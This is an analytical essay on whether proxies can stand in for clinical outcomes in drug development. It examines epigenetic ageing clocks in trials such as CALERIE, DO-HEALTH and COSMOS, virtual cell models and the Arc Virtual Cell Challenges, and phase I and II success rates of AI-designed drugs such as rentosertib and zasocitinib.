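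The dieters' cardiovascular and metabolic health improved, but the change in DunedinPACE accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Researchers stopped following participants when the diet ended, so nobody knows whether the diet prevented disease or deaths. *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans, CALERIETM Trial Analysis* reports that the diet shifted methylation towards older age at sites known to change with age. At sites linked to body weight and smoking, the diet shifted methylation in the opposite direction to being heavier or smoking. DunedinPACE may therefore have responded to weight loss more than to slower ageing.

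The DO-HEALTH trial tested omega-3, vitamin D and a home exercise programme in 2,157 people aged 70 and over. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* (Bischoff-Ferrari, Gängler and colleagues, 2025) measured clocks in 777 of the Swiss participants and found effects amounting to 2.9 to 3.8 months less ageing over three years. Omega-3 slowed a newer version of GrimAge but not the one in the table. Vitamin D and exercise had no effect alone, but adding them to omega-3 slowed PhenoAge further.

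This trial comes closest to showing a clock and clinical outcomes improving together. In the full trial, people taking omega-3 had 10% fewer falls and 13% fewer infections, and people given all three treatments had 61% fewer invasive cancers. But *Vitamin D and exercise in obesity* reports that the trial's main outcomes, including infections, fractures and physical function, did not improve significantly overall. The clock effect also seems too small to explain the cancer result, because being 3.8 months younger should lower the death rate by less than 3%. Either chance exaggerated the cancer result or the treatments prevent cancer in a way that the clocks hardly detect.

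In the COSMOS trial, the multivitamin slowed the GrimAge clock by about six weeks a year and the PhenoAge clock by about 11 weeks, according to *Effects of daily multivitamin-multimineral and cocoa extract supplementation on epigenetic aging clocks* (2026). Cocoa extract did not slow any of the clocks. In the whole trial, neither supplement reduced deaths from all causes, but cocoa extract reduced cardiovascular deaths by 27%, according to *Effects of cocoa extract supplementation on physical performance measures*. A company that relied on the clocks would therefore have chosen the multivitamin over cocoa extract.

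This is only weak evidence against the clocks. Cardiovascular death was a secondary outcome, so the 27% could be partly luck, and the clock study left out people who developed heart disease or cancer. The multivitamin's effect on GrimAge would imply only about 2% fewer deaths, a difference COSMOS was far too small to detect.

Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, had the largest effects. In *Semaglutide slows epigenetic aging in a randomized trial of HIV-associated lipohypertrophy*, Corley, Dwaraka and colleagues (2026) analysed blood from people with HIV and excess abdominal fat. They report that semaglutide lowered PhenoAge by 4.9 years per year compared with placebo, a rate they scaled up from a difference of about three years over 32 weeks. They planned the analysis after the trial and did not correct for testing 17 clocks. Two of the researchers work for TruDiagnostic, which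 sells clock tests.

That trial was designed to measure body fat, and it was too small and short to show an effect on disease. A much larger trial, SELECT, found that semaglutide reduced deaths by about 19% among 17,604 overweight people with heart disease. So semaglutide seems to slow clocks and does prevent deaths, but the two results come from different groups of people, and weight loss could have caused each effect separately.

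### Noise, blood cells and disagreement

In 2022, Albert Higgins-Chen and colleagues reported that two measurements of the same blood sample could differ by up to nine years on some clocks. Suppose each reading has a typical error of two years, and a treatment lowers epigenetic age by 0.3 years, about as much as in DO-HEALTH. Researchers would need about 1,400 people per group to detect the effect, even if people didn't vary in any other way. If the typical error were half a year, they would need about 90.

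Newer versions of the clocks reduce this error by combining many sites that vary together, so a bad measurement at one site matters less. The trials in the table mostly used these versions or DunedinPACE, which its developers built from reliable sites. Better measurement can't remove real short-term changes, though. Johnson and Sinclair note that stress and time of day can temporarily shift a clock's reading.

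Changes in the mix of blood cells can also change a clock's reading. Suppose a site carries the tag on 90% of DNA copies in one type of white cell and on 30% in all the others. If the first type falls from 20% to 10% of the cells, the sample's average falls from 42% to 36%, although no individual cell has changed. Researchers can estimate the cell mix from the same methylation data and adjust for it, and the CALERIE results persisted after this adjustment. But the immune system ages too, so the adjustment might remove part of a real effect.

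Disagreement between clocks is harder to deal with. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test 16 clocks with unrelated errors, they have a 56% chance of at least one significant result. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 16 clocks to 51 studies and proposes trusting a result only if similar clocks agree and a second study repeats it. Mediterranean diets and drugs that block the inflammatory protein TNF passed this test. Senolytics, drugs meant to kill worn-out cells, failed it because clocks moved in different directions within and between five studies.

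This is a sensible rule for weeding out flukes, but agreement between clocks is weaker evidence than it looks. The clocks use the same kind of data, and researchers trained several of them on similar outcomes, so they are likely to share mistakes. Sehgal and colleagues also compared blood before and after treatment, without relying on control groups. The clocks' age estimates fell more in studies of sick people, who may have enrolled at their sickest and would have improved without treatment.

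### Clocks built from causal sites

Most clocks include any site that helps prediction, whether or not methylation there contributes to ageing. Some researchers used Mendelian randomisation to pick sites where methylation seems to have a causal effect, then built separate scores for harmful changes (DamAge) and protective ones (AdaptAge). A good treatment should lower DamAge and raise AdaptAge.

Omega-3 appeared to do this in a study of 69 overweight people, lowering DamAge by 6.1 years and raising AdaptAge by 6.2 in six weeks. A supplement seems unlikely to undo six years of damage so quickly. Sehgal and colleagues found that changes in the two scores correlated at −0.89 across studies, so the second adds little to the first. In the semaglutide trial, neither changed significantly, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out large effects. The choice of sites also depends on the assumptions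 of Mendelian randomisation, which are hard to check for hundreds of thousands of sites at once.

### What validation would require

The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium, an international group of researchers, said in *Biomarkers of aging for the identification and evaluation of longevity interventions* (2023) that the field had no agreed standards for a reliable marker. In its work on validation, the consortium broadly sets four requirements. Laboratories must be able to measure the marker reliably. It must predict disease and death in people other than those who supplied the training data. It must respond to treatments. For the marker to serve as a surrogate endpoint, its response must also predict how much the treatment improves health or survival.

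The best clocks do fairly well on the first two and have made progress on the third. For the fourth, researchers need several treatments with known effects on both the clock and the outcome. A few, including semaglutide and antiretroviral drugs, have some evidence of both. Antiretrovirals lowered PhenoAge and GrimAge in 168 people with HIV, and they prevent deaths. But they do so by suppressing a virus, so researchers can learn little from them about a drug for healthy people.

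Few treatments are suitable because showing that one lengthens healthy people's lives requires the kind of trial that the clock is meant to replace. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by measuring clocks in stored blood from old trials of statins or blood pressure drugs, much as the SABRE project reused old fracture trials. Trials of harmful drugs would be just as useful. If blood samples from the torcetrapib trial survive, researchers could check whether a clock would have predicted the increase in deaths that the drug caused.

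Regulators have not accepted any clock as a surrogate endpoint, and Johnson and Sinclair still described clocks as investigational in May 2026. Johnson works for Tally Health, which sells clock tests, so he had no obvious reason to understate their status. A company would also have to choose a disease to treat, because the FDA has traditionally approved drugs for specific conditions rather than for ageing.

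### Lifespan studies in mice and dogs

Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so researchers can wait to see whether a drug lengthens their lives. A US government programme runs such tests at three laboratories at once, using genetically varied mice. In 2009 it reported that rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent transplant rejection, lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth even when they started taking it at 20 months old, comparable to about age 60 in people.

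Researchers also know how some treatments affect both clocks and lifespan in mice, which they don't know for any treatment in people. Calorie restriction and rapamycin both slow mouse clocks and lengthen mouse lives. But in CALERIE, a human trial, calorie restriction slowed only one of the three main clocks, and Johnson and Sinclair list rapamycin among the treatments with no detectable effect on human clocks. Mouse data can't show whether rapamycin does little for people at the doses tested or the human clocks fail to detect its benefit.

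A longer life doesn't prove slower ageing either. *Beyond the hallmarks of aging* (2025) argues that a few diseases often cause most deaths in a species, so a treatment can lengthen life just by delaying those diseases. Many laboratory mice die of cancer, and doctors use close relatives of rapamycin to treat some cancers. A drug that mainly delayed tumours would extend life more in those mice than in people, who often die of heart disease.

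Pet dogs are a closer match to people. They share people's homes, get many of the same diseases and receive medical care, and large dogs live for only about ten years. The Dog Aging Project is testing rapamycin in several hundred dogs, and the company Loyal has enrolled about 1,300 older dogs in a trial of its drug LOY-002. The FDA's veterinary centre has accepted that LOY-002 has a reasonable expectation of lengthening dogs' lives, a step towards conditional approval for dogs. If researchers measured ageing clocks in these dogs, they could find out within a few years whether dogs with slower clocks lived longer. A good result would make the approach more plausible in people, but it would validate only the dogs' clock.

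### A marker that resists gaming

A clock that predicts well for existing treatments may still not be the "non-Goodhart-able" marker of ageing that Amodei hopes for, because nobody chose statins or semaglutide for their effects on methylation. If an AI searched millions of molecules for the one that lowered GrimAge most, it would probably favour molecules that act on the clock directly. One such drug is decitabine, a leukaemia drug that interferes with methylation itself and greatly changed both DamAge and AdaptAge in five days. It happened to make patients look worse on these clocks, but another drug of this kind might make them look younger. A drug could also lower GrimAge by changing the mix of cells or suppressing the particular proteins that GrimAge estimates.

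A marker would resist this kind of search only if every drug that changed it also changed the person's future health. A blood test is unlikely to meet that standard, because it can't detect every harm in the brain, heart or bones. Causal sites would help only if methylation at those sites accounted for most of ageing, which nobody has shown.

Researchers could make the marker harder to game by combining measures that a single trick is unlikely to distort, such as blood proteins, brain scans, kidney function and walking speed. They could also hide some of the measures from the drugs' designers and use them only as a check. But validating the marker on older drugs would not validate it for drugs selected for their effect on it. Researchers would have to test some of those drugs in mortality trials too, and repeat this whenever the search for drugs became much more powerful or turned to a new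 kind of drug.

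## Can a computer model of the cell replace experiments on cells?

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a real cell will respond to a drug or to a change in one of its genes. If its predictions were accurate, researchers could screen millions of treatments without growing any cells. So far, the best models mostly adapt results already measured in other cells. Even a perfect model of cells in a dish would share those cells' weaknesses as a proxy for a patient.

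### What a virtual cell is meant to do

In 2012, researchers simulated a simple bacterium with all 482 of its known genes, using explicit mathematical rules for each process. Human cells have far more interacting parts, and a small change in one can have a large effect elsewhere. *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (Bunne, Roohani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a neural network that learns from data how cells behave.

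Bunne and colleagues' virtual cell would have two parts. The first would turn measurements of a molecule, cell or tissue into a list of numbers, with similar biological states getting similar lists. The second would be a set of "virtual instruments". One might change the numbers as a drug would change the cell, and another might turn the result into something a biologist can read, such as a microscope image. The model would also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, to help researchers choose which experiments to run next. Bunne and colleagues therefore expect it to guide laboratory work as well as replace some of it.

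### How current models work

Today's models are much narrower, and most predict only gene activity. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA. Researchers can count the RNA copies of each gene in a single cell, which gives about 20,000 numbers.

A model first trains on millions of these lists from undisturbed cells. The developers hide some of the values and adjust the model until it fills them in well. If a cell's other values resemble a liver cell's, for example, the hidden gene for albumin is probably very active. scGPT trained this way on about 33 million cells. Geneformer, another early model, uses the rank order of the genes instead of their exact activity. It trained on about 30 million cells, according to Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report.

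This training shows a model which genes tend to be active together, but not necessarily what happens when someone switches one of them off. To show it that, developers use experiments such as Perturb-seq, in which researchers turn a different gene up or down in each of many cells and measure the activity of all the other genes. The largest early dataset for drugs was Tahoe-100M, with 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines and about 1,100 drug treatments.

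State, a model from the non-profit Arc Institute in California, has two components. Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026) reports that one was trained on data from 167 million undisturbed cells and the other on data from more than 100 million treated cells from 70 cell lines. State predicts how a group of cells will change because measuring a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after treatment.

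### Three different tests

How hard a prediction is depends on what researchers have already measured. Each kind of test has a simple guess that a model should be able to beat.

| To be predicted | Already measured | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|
| A new pair of genes in the same cells | Each gene on its own | Add the two effects |
| A new gene in the same cells | Other genes in those cells | The average effect of the other genes |
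| A known gene in a new type of cell | The same gene in other cells | Copy the effect from the other cells |

A drug company would often want to predict something harder than any of these, such as how a new drug affects a new patient's cells. *PertReason* (2026), a benchmark, covers part of this problem by testing whether models can infer the effects of drugs from the effects of genes.

### Simple guesses did as well as deep learning

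Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven models, including scGPT and Geneformer, with guesses like these. They first used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other half. They did this five times, splitting the pairs at random each time.

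The error for each pair was the distance between predicted and actual activity across the 1,000 most active genes. All seven models had larger errors than the rule that adds the two genes' separate effects. That rule can't predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. But the models were no better at finding interactions than a rule that predicts no change at all, and they rarely identified pairs that reinforce each other.

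The researchers then tested predictions for genes that had not been altered in the training data, using three datasets from two cell lines. No deep-learning model consistently predicted better than the average effect of the genes that had been altered in training. The best method was a simple linear model that used the measured effects of genes in a different cell line. Training on undisturbed cells added little. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models.

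The average is hard to beat because many disturbed cells react alike, for example by growing more slowly. If this shared reaction makes up 80% of the variation in a typical response, a model that predicts only the shared reaction will correlate at about 0.89 with the real result, even though its prediction is the same whichever gene is disturbed. *Systema* (2025) found that average responses performed about as well as three established models across ten datasets, and proposed a way to score models on the effects specific to each disturbed gene.

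### Were the scores fair?

Defenders of the models reply that the usual metrics are badly calibrated, as Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) summarises the argument. An invented example shows how this can happen. Turning down a gene changes 20 of 1,000 measured genes by one unit each, and every measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total squared error of each prediction would be about:

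| Prediction | All 1,000 genes | The 20 genes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 20.8 |
| A repeat of the real experiment | 80 | 1.6 |

When scored across all the genes, a prediction of no change does better than a repeat of the experiment, because the repeat adds its own noise to 980 genes that didn't change. A metric that ranks the real experiment below that prediction can't show whether a model could replace the experiment.

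This is a good objection to some metrics, but it doesn't fully answer Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. In their test on pairs of genes, they also measured errors on only the genes that changed most, and the overall result was the same. Scoring only those genes has its own flaw, because it doesn't penalize a model for predicting hundreds of changes that don't occur. Their benchmark was also limited because it used only four datasets, mostly from cancer cells, which Geneformer's developers had deliberately left out of its training.

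Newer studies still disagree. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, says that several benchmarks have found metrics on which the large models do better, and describes the question as open. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports the opposite on four datasets. Researchers also have many metrics to choose from, and *VCBench* (2026) alone calculates 26 scores.

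Geneformer's lead developer, Christina Theodoris, told the New York Times that such comparisons miss the models' main value, which is to suggest ideas nobody has had. Geneformer picked out genes that might be targets for treating heart disease, and experiments on heart cells supported some of them. To judge how much the model helped, we would also need to know how often the same experiments support genes chosen by experts or by simpler methods.

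### How teams exploited the 2025 challenge

A public contest with hidden answers makes it harder for developers to choose a test that favors their own model. Arc Institute held its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025, using human embryonic stem cells in which it had reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time. Teams received the results for 150 genes. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), another 50 were used for a public ranking and the last 100 for the final one. More than 300 teams submitted final entries.

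Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the three metrics. The first measured the average error across all genes. Another tested whether a model had correctly predicted which genes would change. The third, the discrimination score, tested whether each prediction was closer to the result for the right gene than to the results for other genes.

Almost every model had a higher average error than the simple baseline. The scoring didn't penalise this, so teams could ignore average error and work on the other two metrics. Some teams also found they could raise their discrimination score by exaggerating their predictions.

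Suppose researchers measure the activity of only two genes. Turning down gene A changes their activity by +2 and −2, while turning down gene B changes both by +0.5. A model predicts +0.5 and −0.5 for gene A, which is correct in direction but too small. The prediction's total distance from A's true result is 3, but its distance from B's is only 1, so it matches the wrong gene. If the researchers multiply the prediction by ten, the distances become 6 and 10, and it matches the right one. But the average error per measured gene doubles from 1.5 to 3, which is worse than the error of 2 from predicting no change.

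The third-placed team scaled its predictions this way and explained the effect in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025). The scaling works only if the model predicts the direction of the changes correctly, so the top entries did contain real information. But a researcher who needed to know how strongly a gene would respond could not have relied on them.

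The winners, from the company BioMap, combined a pretrained model with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. They reported that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical baselines on the other two metrics. Arc added another prize based on seven metrics, and a model from the company Altos Labs won it. A regression model came third in that ranking, according to its developer, Turbine.

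### The 2026 challenge

The second contest used the last test in the table, predicting results in a new type of cell. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams saw only undisturbed cells from each test cell line and a list of genes to turn down, though they could train on any other data. Arc chose this task because researchers often can't experiment on the cells they care about most, such as rare cells or cells that don't multiply outside the body. The final ranking combined six metrics.

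DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the results for three final cell lines. Of the 805 teams that finished, these did best:

| Team | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a DNA sequencing company | 0.440 | Statistical methods and its own large dataset |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.335 | 222 public datasets, no pretrained model |
| X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.326 | Large pretrained model corrected with measured effects |

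The next four teams finished within 0.02 of FlowState. One of FlowState's two members was a pharmacy student, according to Yenidüzen's *UKÜ ekibi Sanal Hücre Yarışması’nda dünya ikincisi oldu*.

The top five teams all started from the measured effects of turning down the same genes in other cells, then adjusted those effects for the new cells. They could do this because researchers had already tested 298 of the 300 genes this way in two other cell lines. Even Xaira, whose model had trained on more than 37 million cells, did not rely on it alone.

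Arc found that the entries' predictions varied too little from one cell line to another. When researchers turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten leading models in the validation round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Noise in the experiments may explain part of the gap. If the similarity behaves like a correlation and noise makes up a fifth of the variation in each measurement, the true similarity would be about 0.69, still lower than any of the ten models predicted.

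The models also predicted too many changes. In the validation cells, turning down a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 other genes significantly, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. All the models did worse on a line of brain cancer cells, which responded more strongly than the other two final lines. David Burke, one of Arc's AI advisers, said at the award event that the models do not yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line.

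### Choosing which experiments to run

A model that can't replace experiments may still help researchers choose which ones to run. Google's *CellGemma* describes a model trained on 564 million cell states, including data from patients' tumours. The model predicts how a cell's response will differ from the average response, so it can't score well by repeating the average. Google says it captures nearly 50% more signal than the average does, and that it was the only model in the study to beat the average in all 32 evaluations. These are Google's own tests, and a 50% improvement doesn't measure how close the predictions came to the real results.

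Google and its partners also used CellGemma to look for drugs that would make tumour cells visible to engineered immune cells. They ran more than a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, and tested the most promising drugs on thyroid cancer cells. Several increased the protein that the immune cells recognise. With drug pretreatment, the immune cells eliminated tumour cells that they could not eliminate alone. Google doesn't report how many of the chosen drugs failed or how well drugs picked by an expert would have done. But this is a sensible way to use an imperfect model, because laboratory tests catch its false positives.

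### From a cell line to a patient

Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with results in a cell line, and those results have a correlation of 0.5 with how useful the drugs are in patients. If the errors at the two steps are independent, the correlations multiply:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

A perfect model would raise the first figure from 0.8 to 1, but the total only to 0.5, the predictive validity of the cell line itself. Keeping the imperfect model but finding a cell culture with a correlation of 0.7 would raise the total more, to 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7). Cancer cell lines, which supply much of the training data, have often been poor guides to patients' cancers.

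The computer model can still be worth using because it can test many more drugs. In Scannell and Bosley's model, the best of 1,000 drugs tested in the cell line would have an expected usefulness of 1.6 (0.5 × 3.24). The best of a million simulated drugs would reach 1.9 (0.4 × 4.86), provided the search didn't select drugs that scored well only because of errors in the simulation. Researchers could then test the top candidates in real cells, which would catch many of the simulation's errors but would not correct for the ways the cell line itself differs from patients.

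The model's errors in predicting cells may not be independent of the cells' errors in predicting patients. A model that predicts reactions all cells share but misses those specific to diseased tissue may predict patients' results worse than the product of the two correlations suggests. A model trained on many cell lines and on patient data may filter out the quirks of any one line and do better. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 are compatible with an overall correlation anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, so researchers have to measure the correlation between the model's predictions and patients' results directly.

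Gene activity is also a proxy. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* argues that RNA is only a "fingerprint" of a cell's internal state, and recommends judging models on the result researchers ultimately want, such as whether a cancer drug kills the cells. aiPTO TechBio's *AI-Driven Precision Oncology Startup aiPTO Unveils #1-Ranked DELPHAI Model* says that leading models assume every cell survives treatment. That assumption would hide the resistant cells that cause a relapse. aiPTO sells a model that predicts survival, so it has an interest in making this claim.

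Replacing cell experiments would also save medicine little time, because many of them take only days or weeks. The main gains would be that researchers could try more drugs and study cells they can't grow. However, a model's predictions are hardest to check for those cells.

### Would more data close the gaps?

Supporters of virtual cells say the models have been trained on far too little data. Thirty million cells is a small sample when the body has thousands of cell types and each can respond to countless treatments. In October 2026, Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, announced commitments of almost $2 billion for data and modelling. Its head of science, Alex Rives, still called a working virtual cell "aspirational" at best, and expects it to take many years.

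Illumina's win is some evidence for this view. The company credits both its new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of altering genes in more than 200 cell lines. Illumina's lead over second place was about five times the gap between second and seventh. It has released an open-source version of the algorithm, so other researchers could run it on public data alone to see how much of the lead came from the atlas. FlowState's result suggests that careful use of public data can also work well.

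Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, reports a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels. The study found that better measurements may sometimes help cell models more than additional cells. Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell.

Developers are collecting data from patients' tissue to close the gap between cell lines and patients. Tahoe Therapeutics, Arc and Biohub are building a dataset of 120 million cells that covers 225,000 combinations of drugs and patients. aiPTO is training its model on organoids from more than 500 patients with brain and other nervous system tumours. These cells should represent patients better than old cell lines do, although tumour organoids have limitations of their own.

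Samples taken from patients before and after treatment would be better still, because the drug has acted inside a whole body. But doctors can give each patient only a few drugs, and they don't choose them at random. No such samples exist for a drug that nobody has taken, so a model would have to predict its effect in the body from cells in a dish and from what other drugs did in patients. This is probably harder than predicting from one cell line to another, which the best models of 2026 could do only in part.

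## Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often in people?

Developers mostly test virtual cells against laboratory data, but dozens of drugs that companies chose or designed with AI have entered human trials. Each trial tests a prediction made before the result was known. So far, these drugs seem to pass phase I more often than other drugs. Few have finished phase II, and there is no good evidence that they pass it more often.

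### What the AI chose

Companies call a drug "AI-designed" or "AI-discovered" if AI helped choose its target, design its molecule or find a new disease for it to treat. Choosing a target means predicting that changing a certain protein will help people with a disease, which nobody can confirm without treating patients. Designing a molecule means predicting that a compound will reach a given protein in the body and bind to it without affecting other proteins. Researchers can check much of this in the laboratory within weeks. When AI finds a new use for an existing drug, doctors may already know how safe the drug is, so the main risk is that it won't help.

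The term "AI-designed" has no official definition, and a drug can be called that whether AI made one of these choices or all of them. A success rate for "AI-designed drugs" therefore averages predictions, some of which are much harder than others.

### Success in phase I and phase II

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI. They found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015, and most were still in trials in 2023. The table combines the counts from *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* with the historical rates from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review. The 95% confidence intervals are based on the counts.

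| Phase | Completed | Succeeded | Rate (interval) | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 24 | 21 | 88% (68–97%) | 40–65% |
| II | 10 | 4 | 40% (12–74%) | About 40% |

The phase I result is probably not just luck. Even if 70% of ordinary drugs passed phase I, as the FDA's guide suggests, at least 21 out of 24 would pass by chance only about 4% of the time. The phase II result is much less informative. Norstella's rate for all drugs is 28%, and at that rate at least 4 out of 10 would succeed about 30% of the time. With only 10 drugs tested, the true phase II success rate for AI-designed drugs could be lower than the rate for all drugs, or twice as high.

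Success in phase I, which mainly tests safety and dosing, depends mostly on the molecule, while success in phase II also depends on whether the target matters in the disease. Jayatunga and colleagues infer from the phase I rate that AI is very good at designing or finding molecules with the properties a drug needs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, adds that the ordinary phase II rate suggests AI has not yet made it easier to tell which targets will help patients.

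The two phases don't perfectly separate problems with the molecule from problems with the target. A drug can fail in phase II because too little of it reaches the right tissue. It can also harm people in phase I because of what its target does, as TGN1412 did.

### Other explanations for the phase I rate

AI may not fully explain the phase I results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-known biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Such drugs might have passed phase I just as often if designed without AI.

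Some of the 75 were also existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. According to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, such drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 but made up only about 15% of it by 2023. If 4 of the 21 successes were existing drugs, the success rate for the rest would be 17 out of 20, or 85%, which is close to the overall 21 out of 24. But drugs that entered trials early are the most likely to have finished phase I, so existing drugs could be a larger share of the 24. If they were half of the 24 and all of them passed, the rate for the rest would be 9 out of 12, or 75%.

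Companies also decide for themselves whether a drug moves on from phase I. A start-up with one or two drugs has more reason to continue with a mediocre one than a large company with dozens. This would raise the start-ups' phase I success rate and lower their phase II rate, whether or not they used AI.

The data also have two weaknesses, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*: many of the outcomes come from the companies' own announcements, and companies apply the label "AI-discovered" inconsistently. A safe drug can also stall after phase I. Exscientia's DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its developers dropped it after phase I despite a favourable safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

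A newer survey of the whole industry doesn't provide a new success rate, because it counts drugs that completed a phase, whether or not they passed it. Haque and Sai-Palm presented the survey in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract. They counted 117 drugs from 63 companies, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), an overview by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Sixty had completed phase I and eight had completed phase II. Jayatunga and colleagues had counted ten that completed phase II by the end of 2023, so the two teams must have used different definitions.

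Researchers would need phase II results for about 115 AI-designed drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the true success rate from 28% to 40%. If AI doubled the rate to 56%, about 20 drugs would be enough. Both figures depend on the ordinary rate being exactly 28%, but published estimates range from 28% to about 40%, a gap as large as the smaller improvement.

### Rentosertib, a new target and a new molecule

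Rentosertib is the most ambitious of these drugs to show promise in patients, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and often kills people within a few years. One AI system picked out TNIK, a protein that nobody had tried to block for this disease, and another generated molecules to fit it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development. The drug then passed a phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

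The phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that 17 received a placebo and 18 received each of three dosing schedules. Patients could keep taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

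Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98 mL, while those on placebo lost 20 mL. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from +11 mL to +186 mL on the drug and from −116 mL to +76 mL on placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that a useless drug would differ from placebo by at least this much about 7% of the time. That calculation doesn't account for this being the best result of three dosing schedules. According to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development, liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common treatment-related reasons patients stopped treatment.

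Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase III trial. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, treat them for 52 weeks and measure how quickly their lung capacity declines. That is a much better test of TNIK, but the main results aren't expected until October 2029, according to the trial registry entry cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

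*AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) estimates that the 18 months of discovery work would have taken three to four years by traditional methods. AI may therefore have saved about two years, but the phase III trial alone will take about three years.

### REC-994 and other disappointments

Recursion, a US company, used AI to repurpose a known compound, which it called REC-994, for cerebral cavernous malformation. In this disease, clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. Researchers switched off a gene linked to the disease in human blood vessel cells in a dish. They then used software to find compounds that made the cells look healthy again, with the cells' appearance serving as the proxy for a compound's effect in people.

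In a phase II trial with 62 patients, REC-994 seemed safe. IntuitionLabs reports that lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo. Each group had only about 20 patients, so the difference is roughly five people and could easily be chance. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes the decision as part of post-merger cost-cutting that ended three programmes. ProMarket says the early sign of benefit did not hold up. Both explanations are plausible, since a company that needs to save money tends to cut its weakest drugs first.

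Anyone counting just after the first results might have recorded REC-994 as a phase II success. BenevolentAI's eczema ointment, BEN-2293, is also easy to misclassify. According to IntuitionLabs, its 28-day trial in 91 adults met its safety goal, but the drug did not significantly reduce itching or inflammation.

Verge Genomics used AI to find its ALS drug, VRG50635. The company tested it in patients in a phase Ib trial, hoping it would lower neurofilament, the marker of nerve damage that supported tofersen's approval. Neurofilament rose instead. This would count as a phase I failure in a table of success rates, although the failure was in the prediction that the drug would help patients.

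### Zasocitinib, a better molecule for a known target

The strongest clinical results are for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. It blocks TYK2, a protein that helps carry inflammatory signals inside immune cells. Two phase III trials compared the drug with a placebo and with Otezla, an older pill, in 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Takeda expects an FDA decision in the first quarter of 2027.

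Zasocitinib is a good test of molecular design because Takeda compared it directly with Sotyktu, another TYK2 blocker, which the FDA approved in 2022. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. Since both drugs block the same protein, the difference must come from the molecules or their doses. These results don't show that AI can choose targets, because researchers already had good evidence that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis.

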